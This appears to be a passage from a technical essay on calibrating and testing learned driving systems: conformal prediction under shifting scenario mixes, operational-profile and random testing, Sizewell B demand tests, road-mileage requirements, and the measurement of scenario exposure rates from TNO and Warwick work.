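| 300 in that class | The class with six tests | 0.001 |
| 300 in that class | Whichever class is now worst | 0.0023 |
| 300 in every class | Whichever class is worst | 0.001 |

The 300 extra tests are 0.1 × 3,000, which matches the possible increase in a class's share. Adding them to one class lengthens the test programme by 10 per cent, and adding them to all five lengthens it by 50 per cent. The maker then doesn't need to know the exact deployment mix, only that no class's share exceeds its estimate by more than 0.1. The number of extra tests grows with the number of classes, so 240 classes would need 72,000, or 24 times the original programme.

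If the maker doesn't know the mix, any class might make up all of use. The number of failure-free tests each class needs is then ln(1/d) divided by the target. For a bound of 0.001, that is about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for the five classes. Exposure data can greatly reduce this number even if it is too coarse to give exact weights. If the maker can show that no class exceeds half of use, 1,500 tests per class are enough.

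City, University of London's entry for the paper in the UK's 2021 research assessment describes a multimillion-pound test project that was using the theory to plan its tests of a nuclear protection system. Bishop and Povyakalo point out that the classes can be groups of similar program inputs, which would include scenario classes. A learned system may have trouble meeting the requirement of no test failures. Engineers can correct a protection system after a failure and restart the tests, but a model that misses one case in ten has only a 4 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. Conformal calibration allows misses and adjusts the threshold to account for them.

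### The average inside each class

The main objection to separate bounds is that each is still an average over the cases within its class. Suppose that 95 per cent of the wet-night cases in a catalogue are drizzle and 5 per cent are downpours. The system misses every downpour case and 5.3 per cent of the drizzle cases, so its miss rate for the class is the promised 10 per cent. In a region where half the wet-night cases are downpours, the miss rate would be 53 per cent. The maker therefore doesn't need to measure how often wet nights occur, but still needs to know what share of them have downpours.

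Field recordings show how common downpours are, but if they aren't labelled with true answers, they may not show what threshold the system needs. Han and colleagues prove that when classes are defined by the true answer, even unlimited unlabelled field cases cannot determine the right thresholds unless the maker assumes some link between the catalogue and the field. Whether the cases within a class differ between the catalogue and the field is an empirical question.

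The obvious remedy is to split the class, giving drizzle and downpours their own thresholds, but each new class needs its own data. Halving the bin widths of the three variables remaining in the VerticalCAS grid would produce about eight times as many classes, and a miss rate of 0.1 per cent would then require roughly 610 million cases. Splitting also helps only if it separates easy cases from hard ones. If the system handles light and heavy rain equally well, one class is enough for both. But a class that looks uniform to an engineer may contain a condition that this model handles badly.

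### Guarantees for every input and for families of mixes

Continued splitting would eventually give every possible input its own class. For continuous inputs, a guarantee for each of these classes is impossible without further assumptions about the data, unless the prediction sets are usually infinite.

The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues resembles the earlier one for classes missing from the catalogue. Any exact camera image has practically no chance of appearing in the catalogue, so the calibration data cannot rule out any distance to the truck in the image. The prediction set for that image must therefore contain each possible distance with a probability of at least 1 − a, where a is the miss rate. If a is 10 per cent, the set must be infinitely wide at least 90 per cent of the time.

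A weaker demand is that the bound hold in every group of inputs that makes up at least some minimum share of the distribution, however the group is defined. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) shows that this hardly helps. One crude method is to lower the miss rate for the whole distribution to the target miss rate times the minimum share. A 10 per cent miss rate in every group of at least 1 per cent would then require an overall miss rate of 0.1 per cent. On the 50/50 catalogue of the two-class example, this raises the threshold from 4.94 to 18.6 metres. The paper proves that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the distribution. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) still describes such results as fundamental limits.

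Limiting the groups or mixes in advance gives more useful guarantees. Barber and colleagues consider groups of inputs that lie close together, so that a patient's prediction would be reliable on average for similar patients. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (2023) also discusses limiting how the mix can change, for example by requiring the new distribution of inputs to stay near the old one or differ from it only smoothly.

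*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method in which the maker chooses a family of weight functions, each describing one possible change from the calibration mix to the mix in use. If every function in the family is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions, the method guarantees the chosen statistical coverage for every mix in the family at once. The list can describe overlapping groups, which ordinary class-by-class calibration doesn't allow.

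Overlapping groups could save a great deal of data. The 240 classes in the earlier example combine only 16 separate conditions of weather, light, road type and speed, so a maker could ask for a guarantee in each condition instead of each combination. The bound would then hold for all rain cases together, for all night cases together, and for a region that has more rain but is otherwise the same. It wouldn't necessarily hold for rainy nights, or if rain and darkness both became twice as common. Rainy nights would then be four times as common, which a sum of separate effects for rain and darkness cannot reproduce. Adding a group for each of the 95 pairs of conditions would cover this change, but not every change that involves three conditions at once.

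For families too flexible for an exact guarantee, Gibbs and colleagues estimate the statistical coverage under each change of mix. The maker still has to choose the family, which takes some knowledge of how the system is used. For example, the maker may know that two cities differ in how much it rains but not in which roads people drive on in the rain.

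## The case for sampling from operation itself

A maker who draws calibration cases at random from actual use needs no scenario classes, weights or exposure rates. In the rainy city of the two-class example, about 80 per cent of such a sample would be wet nights, and ordinary split conformal prediction would give a threshold of about 6.25 metres even if nobody had recorded the weather. The sample would also contain roughly the right share of downpours, and of conditions that no engineer has thought to list.

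Software reliability researchers have long argued for this kind of evidence. In their view, a program has a failure probability only for a particular pattern of use.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, express this as a formula. If Q(x) is the probability that input x occurs in operation, then

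failure probability = sum of Q(x) over every input x on which the program fails.

The program determines which inputs enter the sum. Its users and surroundings determine how much each input adds.

In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) of AT&T Bell Laboratories set out a systematic way to work out these probabilities and proposed dividing development and testing effort among a system's functions according to how much people use them. Musa (1999) gives example probabilities for some functions of a telephone system: 0.18 for one kind of voice call when answered, 0.17 for the same kind when unanswered, and 0.15 for a fax. If the software failed on every fax and nothing else, its failure probability would be 0.15 for these customers and zero for customers who never send a fax. A test suite with one case per function would give the same result for both groups.

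### Partition testing and random testing

Partition testing is an older counterpart of scenario-based testing. A tester divides the possible inputs into subdomains and tries one or a few from each. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) compares this method with random testing, which spreads the same number of tests over the whole input domain and ignores the subdomains.

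Hamlet and Taylor started from an earlier simulation by Duran and Ntafos with 25 subdomains. Each subdomain had a 2 per cent chance of being one where the program almost always failed, and in the others it failed less than 5 per cent of the time. One test in each subdomain was about as effective as 32 random tests. Hamlet and Taylor then varied the failure rates, the number of subdomains and the number of tests in each, and random testing was always at least 80 per cent as effective as partition testing. In further models, partition testing did clearly better only when it put extra tests where failures were likely, and dividing up the domain for the sake of completeness gained little.

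Hamlet and Taylor also asked how much confidence a program deserves once it has passed its tests, and the two methods differ much more on this than on finding failures. About 4.6 million failure-free tests drawn from operation give 99 per cent confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs. One successful test in each of 100 subdomains shows only that it fails less than about once in 25 runs, and even this treats the 100 tests as a random sample of use.

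People expect more from subdomains because they assume that if a program succeeds on one input, it will succeed on every other input in the same subdomain. That would be true if the program either succeeded on all inputs in the subdomain or failed on all of them. But a tester who knew this about every subdomain would be close to a proof that the program is correct, and would hardly need to test it.

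Hamlet and Taylor still consider partition testing essential for debugging. They describe it as the only way to target catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that they would otherwise first appear in service. They also don't recommend random testing as an everyday method, because running millions of tests is practical only if a machine can judge the results. This is a serious obstacle for learned systems, because their makers often have to pay people to supply the correct answers.

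### What testing leaves behind

Finding a failure is useful because engineers can then fix it, so Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by the failure probability that remains after the fixes. Operational testing draws inputs with the probabilities Q. In debug testing, testers choose inputs they expect to fail or that fill a gap in coverage. In the model, each fix removes one "failure region", a set of failing inputs, and causes no new failures.

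In one of their examples, a program has a large failure region that adds 0.01 to the failure probability and five small ones that add 0.001 each, for a total of 0.015. The target is 0.01, so the testers have to find either the large region or all five small ones. Each method gets six tests. The debug testers divide the inputs into six subdomains, each with one failure region, and run one test in each. They have such good intuition about the small regions that each of those five tests has a 50 per cent chance of triggering a failure, while the test aimed at the large region has a 1 per cent chance.

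| Result of six tests | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least one failure | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Reaches the target | 5.8% | 4.1% |
| Average failure probability afterwards | 0.0144 | 0.0124 |

The debug testers almost always find something to fix and leave a slightly better program on average, but they are less likely to reach the target. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case the "debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding and fixing failures that users would rarely encounter.

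Debug testing can also easily outperform operational testing, and would always reach the target if its five tests were certain to hit the small regions. Once failures in use are very rare, operational tests will almost never produce one, so only debug testing offers any hope of further improvement. But debug testing cannot demonstrate the resulting reliability, because the share of tests that fail depends on how the testers chose them. Its results may also be less predictable. Frankl and colleagues report preliminary findings by Pizza and Strigini that debug testers who do better on average could still be more likely to deliver a program with an unacceptably high failure probability.

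### Scenarios and miles

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies this work to automated driving. It describes an operational design domain as an operational profile without its distribution. Dividing the domain into logical scenarios and testing some of each is then a form of partition testing. Mile-based testing, in which the vehicle accumulates miles of ordinary driving, resembles random testing because situations arise at their natural rates.

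The probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario is the sum q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …, where q is a class's share in use and m is now the probability of failure within that class. Full scenario coverage provides neither the shares nor the failure probabilities, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is unknown even at 100 per cent coverage. They accept that scenario tests can yield a risk estimate if the maker also supplies the probability distribution across the logical scenarios and within each one.

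They also adapt the model of Frankl and colleagues to ask which kind of testing leaves the safer vehicle. Suppose the vehicle has a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction f of the scenarios it meets in use, and engineers remove the fault completely if a test exposes it. After t randomly drawn scenarios, the expected failure probability is

f × (1 − f)ᵗ.

Now suppose that the fault affects only one of n scenario classes, that a test in this class exposes it with probability d, and that the testers divide their t tests equally among the classes. The expected failure probability is then

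f × (1 − d)^(t/n).

If testers sample within the class at the frequencies found in operation, f equals d times the class's share of use. The method that puts more tests into the faulty class is then better. Scenario-based testing puts t/n tests there, and mile-based testing puts about t times the class's share. Scenario-based testing is therefore better if the class makes up much less than 1/n of use, and worse if it makes up much more. For a fault spread evenly over all classes, scenario-based testing is better only if a chosen scenario is more likely to expose the fault than a random one.

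The earlier 240-class example, where 12 common classes account for 95 per cent of use, shows how much is at stake in each case. Suppose the testers run 2,400 tests, ten per class, and the fault affects a tenth of the scenarios in its class.

| | Fault in a rare class | Fault in a common class |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the class in use | 0.022% | 7.9% |
| Scenario tests find the fault | 65% | 65% |
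| Random scenarios find the fault | 5% | over 99.99% |
| Failures left per 100,000 scenarios, after scenario tests | 0.8 | 276 |
| Failures left per 100,000 scenarios, after random scenarios | 2.1 | practically none |

Scenario-based testing prevents 1.3 more failures per 100,000 scenarios than testing on random scenarios when the fault is rare, but 276 fewer when the fault is common. Its advantage has little effect on the average failure rate because it does better only in situations the vehicle seldom encounters.

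Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with an old study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60 per cent of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Removing 1,000 such faults would lower the failure rate only as much as removing one that causes a failure every five years. A search for unusual scenarios may turn up mostly 5,000-year bugs, whereas ordinary driving tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first.

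This argument is weaker for vehicles than for office software. Frankl and colleagues measure a fault's importance only by how often it causes failures, not by the consequences. But a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of use may kill someone, and in a fleet of 5,000 vehicles with the same pattern of use, it would appear about once a year. The assumption that fixes introduce no new faults is also doubtful, since retraining a neural network to correct one error can change its behaviour elsewhere.

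### Failure-free demands at Sizewell B

Nuclear engineers have put operational testing into practice. IEC 61508, an international functional safety standard, recommends statistical testing and states assumptions for it. For systems that have to act only occasionally, Bishop and Povyakalo list five:

- The test data have the same distribution as the demands in operation.
- The tests are independent of each other with respect to the cause of a failure.
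- The testers have an adequate way to detect any failure.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of the tests fails.

The number of tests then follows from a short calculation. If a system fails on one demand in 1,000, it passes a single test with probability 0.999 and N independent tests with probability 0.999ᴺ. For 99 per cent confidence, a system this bad must have at most a 1 per cent chance of passing them all:

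0.999ᴺ ≤ 0.01, so N ≥ ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.999), or about 4,600.

A worse system would be even less likely to pass. After about 4,600 demands without a failure, the tester can therefore claim a failure probability below 0.001 with 99 per cent confidence. The 5,000 simulated demands at Sizewell B give slightly more confidence, about 99.3 per cent.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of demand classes, because random draws from operation weight the classes correctly whether there are five or 5,000. Bounding each class separately at 0.001 would take thousands of tests per class. This saving depends entirely on the first assumption, and the bound for mismatched profiles shows how quickly the saving disappears when that assumption fails.

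May, Hughes and Lunn (1995) warn in *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* that when a computer model of the plant generates the test inputs, it must reproduce how those inputs are distributed in operation, not just produce inputs that the plant could have produced.

The software-based protection system at Sizewell B was originally required to have a failure probability no worse than 0.0001, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). Showing this at the same confidence would have taken about 46,000 failure-free demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported the 0.0001 figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 0.001 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. The regulators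 accepted the revised figure based on the production process and an extensive analysis of the code. The statistical tests were done only after the reactor had its licence, and they supported the regulators' decision.

A protection system is also unusually easy to test in this way. The right response to each simulated incident is to shut down the reactor, so testers can recognise a failure. The software restarts from the same state each time, which helps make the tests independent. Driving is harder to test this way because successive moments on a road are much alike, and a person can take some time to judge whether a vehicle responded correctly.

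### How much driving a low failure rate requires

Rare and serious failures require an enormous amount of testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) starts from a well-known RAND Corporation study. In 2013, American traffic had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, RAND's method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. A test fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need 55 years. A large commercial service can cover that distance much sooner, but only by exposing the public to the risk that testing was supposed to measure beforehand.

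Other industries set targets that are even harder to demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement of one failure in a billion hours for some flight-critical aircraft systems. By the same calculation, demonstrating this with 99 per cent confidence would take 4.6 billion failure-free hours, or about 525,000 years of continuous operation.

Calibrating a conformal threshold takes far less data than proving a very low crash rate, because the tolerable miss rate is usually much higher. A threshold for a miss rate of 1 per cent is finite with 99 cases and fairly stable with a few thousand. The mileage required therefore rules out proving a very low crash rate before release, but it does not rule out sampling from operation to check how often a camera misjudges the distance to a truck.

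Rare classes remain a problem at any practical sample size. A class that makes up one demand in 1,000 will appear about five times in 4,600 tests. Even if the system passes all five, its failure probability within that class could be as high as 60 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. A maker therefore still needs deliberate scenario tests for rare dangers, such as a child running into the road.

### Prior evidence and simulation

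Makers usually know something about a vehicle before it reaches public roads, and the 2019 study by Zhao and colleagues uses such knowledge to reduce the mileage needed. If the engineering goal is a vehicle 100 times safer than human drivers, the assessor only has to state the probability that the vehicle has already met this goal, rather than describe every belief about the fatality rate. Among all the beliefs consistent with that probability, the method uses those that make the final claim weakest. In the worst case for the claim "no worse than human drivers", the vehicle either just meets the goal or is very slightly worse than human drivers, and there must be enough miles to distinguish between these two possibilities.

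| Basis of the claim | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| RAND's method, no prior evidence | 275 million |
| 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence that the vehicle meets the goal | 476 million |

The result depends heavily on the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who began 95 per cent confident that the vehicle met the goal would need no miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence could come from simulations, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Verifying the subsystem is a reasonable source of confidence, but the case then rests largely on the subsystem and on a judgement about what percentage its verification justifies.

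Simulated driving can supply far more cases than road tests, but testers still have to show that its failure rate matches the road's. Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose testing the vehicle in both settings and checking that the two estimates agree within a chosen tolerance. In their example, 500 road scenarios produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4 per cent. After some improvements, the simulator's rate agrees with the road's to within two percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence. The testers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and estimate a simulated rate between 2.7 and 3.0 per cent. Adding the two-point tolerance on either side gives a road rate between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent.

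The 500 road scenarios alone give a range of about 1.8 to 5.0 per cent, so adding the 50,000 simulations did not change the upper limit. A smaller tolerance would help, but most of the uncertainty about the match in this example comes from the road sample, and reducing that uncertainty would take more road driving.

### Releasing in stages and recording without control

A maker can also collect operational evidence gradually, by releasing a few vehicles first and adding more as the record grows. Each stage then provides evidence for the next, but the next stage should be small. Suppose an assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely and then sees N cases without a failure. The probability that the next M cases are also free of failures is

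(N + 1) ÷ (N + M + 1).

If the next stage is as long as the whole record so far, the probability that it will also be clean is about one half. If it is ten times as long, the probability is about 9 per cent, and if it is a tenth as long, about 91 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the new vehicles work in the same conditions as the old ones, so a clean record from sunny suburbs is weak evidence about a stage that adds mountain roads in winter.

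Software updates complicate staged release further, because the early miles were driven by a system that has since changed. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues tried to handle this with growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as engineers correct a program. They used 51 months of data on how often human drivers took over from Waymo's test vehicles. Such models can help plan road tests, but takeovers are not a measure of safety. According to the 2025 paper, even a model with a good record can sometimes be seriously wrong.

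Recording the learned system's output without letting it control the vehicle avoids most of the risk. A person drives while the system runs on the same camera images, and the vehicle stores the system's output without acting on it. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, includes direct samples from the actual process among the ways to obtain a realistic test profile. For a system that estimates the distance to the truck ahead, such recordings could provide nearly the right mix of calibration cases before the system controls a vehicle.

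The maker has to choose the stored cases at random from many drives. If the recorder saves only hard braking and other striking events, the result is another catalogue of difficult scenarios. Someone also has to find the true distance in every case used for calibration.

Recordings are less informative about how the system would drive. A human driver decides when to slow down and how closely to follow the truck ahead, so the recordings contain the situations that human driving leads to. A system that follows more closely or brakes later would create different situations, and we can measure how often they occur only when the system is driving.

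## Whether exposure rates can be measured finely enough

Reweighting replaces the catalogue's mix with measured shares, so an error in a share causes an error in the miss rate. The effect is mild with two common classes. The threshold of 6.25 metres for the rainy city is based on wet nights making up 80 per cent of cases. If the true share is 85 per cent, the miss rate rises only from 10 to 10.6 per cent. Measurement gets harder when there are many classes, when some are rare, and when the shares of combined conditions matter.

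Methods for assessing automated vehicles often take exposure rates as given. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), for example, lists exposure among the inputs that someone else has to calculate. TNO, the Dutch research organisation, has published some of the most detailed work on how to calculate it.

### Counting scenarios per hour

TNO's StreetWise is a method and a database for extracting scenarios from recorded driving. Its software first detects activities, such as braking or changing lane, and then searches for combinations of them. In a cut-in, for example, a vehicle changes lane and becomes the vehicle directly ahead. The exposure rate is the number of scenarios found divided by the hours of driving.

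The main data set comes from 20 experienced drivers who each drove the same 50-kilometre route six times, on urban roads, rural roads and highways, for a total of 6,000 kilometres in 63 hours. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) reports the counts for three kinds of scenario. *How certain are we that our automated driving system is safe?* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) gives the standard error of the rate as the square root of the count, divided by the hours, if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The last column shows the result for the 63 hours.

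| Scenario | Count | Rate per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 0.6 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| The car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.6 | 0.3 |

These errors are between 3 and 6 per cent of the rates, which is precise enough for most purposes. But the Poisson formula assumes that one scenario does not make another more or less likely, that the expected rate stays constant, and that two scenarios of the same kind do not happen at the same moment (de Gelder and colleagues, 2021, *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*). Changes in traffic easily violate the second assumption. Suppose cut-ins happen 8 times an hour in busy traffic and 1.4 times an hour in quiet traffic, and half the hours are busy. The average is still 4.7, but the standard error over 63 hours is 0.5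 instead of 0.3. De Gelder and Op den Camp also give a version of the formula that uses the observed variation from hour to hour, which would account for this difference.

Neither version accounts for scenarios that the software misses. If the software found 80 per cent of the real cut-ins, and 95 per cent of its detections were correct, the true rate would be 5.6 an hour, well outside the error bars around 4.7. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, TNO's report on StreetWise (de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues, 2024), lists missed scenarios as one of several sources of uncertainty. A car with only forward-facing sensors can also miss crossing traffic.

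StreetWise's categories can also overlap. A car that is overtaken in a tunnel is in both an overtaking scenario and a tunnel scenario. This does little harm when TNO estimates risk, because adding up the risks of overlapping categories can only overstate the total. But weighting a calibration set requires shares that add up to 1, so a maker who wants to use such rates has to divide the driving into classes that don't overlap and count again.

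### Estimating the values inside a class

A rate of 4.7 cut-ins an hour doesn't show how many of them are dangerously close. For that, TNO estimates a probability density over the quantities that describe a cut-in, such as the gap and the two speeds. Its usual method is kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded scenario and averages the curves. Their width determines how far the estimate spreads beyond the data.

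The method needs far more data as the number of quantities grows. At its standard rate of convergence, ignoring constants, matching the accuracy that 1,000 cases give for one quantity takes about 63,000 cases for four quantities and 250 million for ten. De Gelder and colleagues note in their review of scenario metrics that researchers therefore often assume the quantities are independent. They can then estimate each one separately, but they miss any relationship between the quantities, such as a tendency for small gaps to occur with large speed differences.

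Even with four quantities, the choice of method can matter more than the amount of data. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) estimated the density of 2,916 cut-ins from drone recordings of German motorways. They used both kernel density estimation and a normalizing flow, a neural network that learns to distort a simple bell-shaped distribution until it fits the data. They then simulated a driver model in cut-ins drawn from each density. The estimated probability of a collision was about 40 times higher with kernel density estimation than with the normalizing flow.

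Checks against cut-ins held back from the fit did not settle which estimate was better. The flow fitted those cut-ins better overall, but kernel density estimation did as well or better on the most extreme ones. As de Gelder and colleagues point out, nobody knows the true collision probability. Repeating the analysis doesn't reveal the problem, because with all the data, kernel density estimation gave almost the same answer in each of 50 repetitions. The flow's answer was far outside the narrow error bars those repetitions would give.

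Collisions happen at the edge of the density, where there are few data and the two methods differ most. A conformal threshold for a 10 per cent miss rate depends mainly on more ordinary cases, so it would probably change much less. The same recordings could therefore be enough to calibrate a distance estimate but not to estimate a crash rate.

### Which scenarios are reasonably foreseeable

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping makes the edge of the density a legal matter. It requires that the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". De Gelder and Op den Camp turn "reasonably foreseeable" into a number by choosing a rate, such as once in 10 hours, and looking for a range of values that scenarios leave no more often than that:

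exposure rate × probability of a value outside the range = chosen rate

The vehicle ahead brakes 20.6 times an hour. If the chosen rate for braking scenarios outside the range is 0.1 an hour, the range must contain 1 − 0.1/20.6 = 99.5 per cent of braking scenarios.

They calculated the ranges using kernel density estimation and, separately, extreme value theory, which fits a special distribution to only the most extreme tenth of the values.

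| Limit of the foreseeable range | Once in 10 hours: density / extreme values | Once in 100 hours: density / extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest average braking by the vehicle ahead (m/s²) | 3.01 / 2.34 | 5.41 / 3.36 |
| Lowest speed of a vehicle cutting in, as a share of the car's own | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.10 / 0.42 |
| Lowest speed of a slower vehicle ahead, as a share of the car's own | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.27 |

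Part of the difference arises because the density method limits several quantities together and allows many different ranges, while the other method limits only one quantity. Still, the gap in the last column is large. Average braking of 5.41 m/s² is close to the 6 m/s² that the study takes as a driver's maximum, while 3.36 m/s² is much gentler. A maker could include or leave out a region of hard braking by choosing one method over the other.

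The limits for once in 100 hours also lie beyond the most extreme scenarios in the data. De Gelder and Op den Camp's rule of thumb is that estimating a rate of once in 100 hours requires roughly 100 hours of data, and they had 63. They consider much lower rates more suitable for large-scale deployment, and estimating those would require correspondingly more hours of driving.

An earlier method by Nakamura and colleagues assumes that the quantities are independent and that each follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between two fixed limits. De Gelder and Op den Camp could not justify those assumptions for their own data. They add that the earlier method would have given different ranges, and that there is no objective truth to compare either set against.

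### Coarse grades and public statistics

A maker without recordings can start from the exposure grades of ISO 26262, which go down from E4 by a factor of about ten per step, with E0 for situations that nobody considers credible. These grades suit a hazard analysis, where an engineer needs to know roughly how serious a problem is, but they are too coarse to use as weights. Suppose a grade shows only that wet nights are between a tenth as common as dry days and equally common. Their share in the two-class example is then between 9 and 50 per cent, and the right threshold is between 2.7 and 4.9 metres. The maker could safely choose 4.9 metres, but the prediction sets may then be almost twice as wide as necessary.

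Public statistics are more precise. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) cites a framework by Hiller and colleagues that compares recorded driving with map data, weather records, traffic counts and accident databases. These sources can show how often it rains in a city, how many kilometres of each road type it has, and how busy its roads are at night.

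Weather and traffic records rarely show how often road type, light and weather conditions occur together while people are driving. A weather station records how long it rained but not how much people drove in the rain, and a traffic counter may not record the weather. StreetWise matches each recorded position and time with a map and a weather database, so that every scenario includes its road type, light and weather. This gives joint counts, but only for the places and times of the recorded drives.

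### Rare classes and empty classes

Ten factors with five levels each, such as five kinds of weather and five speed bands, make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 classes. The 63 hours contain 1,888 scenarios of the three kinds in the table of counts. Even if each fell into a different class, more than 99.9 per cent of the classes would be empty.

A class that never appeared in 6,000 kilometres could still occur as often as once in 2,000 kilometres, at the 95 per cent confidence level. If a class occurs r times per kilometre, the probability of not meeting it in 6,000 kilometres is exp(−6,000r), which falls to 5 per cent when r is 3/6,000. At that rate, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year might meet it seven times a year.

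This limit applies only to driving like that in the sample. The StreetWise drivers drove by day and in good weather, so their recordings contain no wet nights and give no limit for how often wet nights occur elsewhere.

The unseen classes together can account for a much larger share of driving than any one of them. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate their total share, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the number of cases. If 200 of the 1,888 scenarios were the only members of their classes, the estimate would be about 11 per cent of driving. TNO describes the problem as a heavy tail, in which a new scenario can still turn up after millions of kilometres. De Gelder and colleagues suggest that estimates for very rare scenarios, such as those that involve a dirty sensor, may have to rely partly on expert judgement.

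Under Bhattacharyya and Barber's theorem on estimated shares, a maker who only wants to guarantee the average miss rate doesn't need an accurate rate for every class. But the catalogue must have calibration cases in the classes that appear in the field sample, and a catalogue of a few thousand cases can't fill 9.8 million classes. Dividing the domain very finely therefore fails for lack of calibration cases, even where the field data would be good enough.

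Claims about rare and serious failures require more precise exposure rates. Suppose a system fails in half the cases of a certain class, and the maker knows only that the class makes up between one in a million and one in ten thousand of all cases. The class then adds between 0.0000005 and 0.00005 to the overall failure probability. Both figures are negligible if the tolerable miss rate is 10 per cent. But if the target is a failure probability of 0.00001, the class could contribute anywhere from a twentieth of the target to five times the target.

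TNO's error bars include some of this uncertainty. De Gelder and Op den Camp combine the uncertainties of the exposure rate, the density and the simulations. They use bootstrapping for the density, which means redrawing the recorded scenarios at random, with repeats, and estimating the density again each time. In StreetWise's example of an adaptive cruise control, the error bars shrink as the data grow from 20 to 60 hours. But bootstrapping can only repeat recorded scenarios, so it can't show the effect of a kind of scenario that never appeared. De Gelder and Op den Camp say that a reliable risk estimate would take much more data than they had.

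### The Warwick measure of representativeness

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, at the University of Warwick, propose a way to compare a scenario catalogue with the mix of scenarios in use when that mix is uncertain. They use the total variation distance, which is also an upper bound on the statistical coverage a maker can lose by calibrating on the catalogue. In their numerical example, they report a distance between 0.001 and 0.005 and conclude that the catalogue is highly representative, but the numbers they state for the two mixes give a distance of about 0.11.

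The example has five factors with two levels each, which makes 32 classes: weather (clear or adverse), road (highway or urban), time (day or night), traffic (light or heavy) and speed (up to or above 50 km/h). The paper states a prior for operation, meaning the mix an analyst expects before seeing field data. In this prior, 60 per cent of driving is on highways and 65 per cent is by day. Weather and speed depend on the road, and traffic depends on the time of day.

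The catalogue has 1,600 made-up scenarios that deliberately include more of the difficult conditions than the prior does. The Warwick team multiplied the prior's probabilities by 1.4 for adverse weather, 1.3 for urban roads, 1.25 for night, 1.2 for heavy traffic and 1.15 for low speed, then rescaled each factor's probabilities to add up to 1. For road type, the prior's 0.60 for highway and 0.40 for urban become 0.60 and 0.40 × 1.3 = 0.52, which rescale to 53.6 per cent and 46.4 per cent. Multiplying the rescaled probabilities across the factors gives the share of each of the 32 classes. Half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares and the prior's is 0.106.

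The last column of the table shows a third mix, which keeps the prior's overall share for each factor but treats the five factors as independent.

| | Prior for operation | Catalogue | Independent factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, highway, day, light traffic, above 50 km/h | 13.3% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Adverse, urban, night, heavy traffic, up to 50 km/h | 1.7% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Distance from the prior, all 32 classes | 0 | 0.106 | 0.173 |

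Assuming independence distorts the mix more than the deliberate oversampling does. It also makes the most difficult class less than half as common as it is in the prior. A maker who multiplied exact public statistics for each factor to get the weights could end up further from the true mix than with no weights at all. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against ignoring dependencies between factors and recommend testing how much the result changes.

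The reported distance is so much smaller because of the way the method combines the prior with observed counts. The prior has a weight, which works like a number of imaginary cases. The estimated share of a class in use is

(prior weight × prior share + observed count) ÷ (prior weight + number of observed cases).

The team let the prior weight vary from 5 to 20. If the observed cases are 1,600 in number and have the same proportions as the catalogue, they pull the estimate almost all the way to the catalogue's own mix. The distance between the catalogue and the estimated mix is then

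prior weight ÷ (prior weight + 1,600) × distance between the catalogue and the prior.

| Prior weight | Reported distance | Formula with a distance of 0.106 | Distance that would reproduce the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00114 | 0.0003 | 0.366 |
| 10 | 0.00227 | 0.0007 | 0.366 |
| 20 | 0.00452 | 0.0013 | 0.366 |

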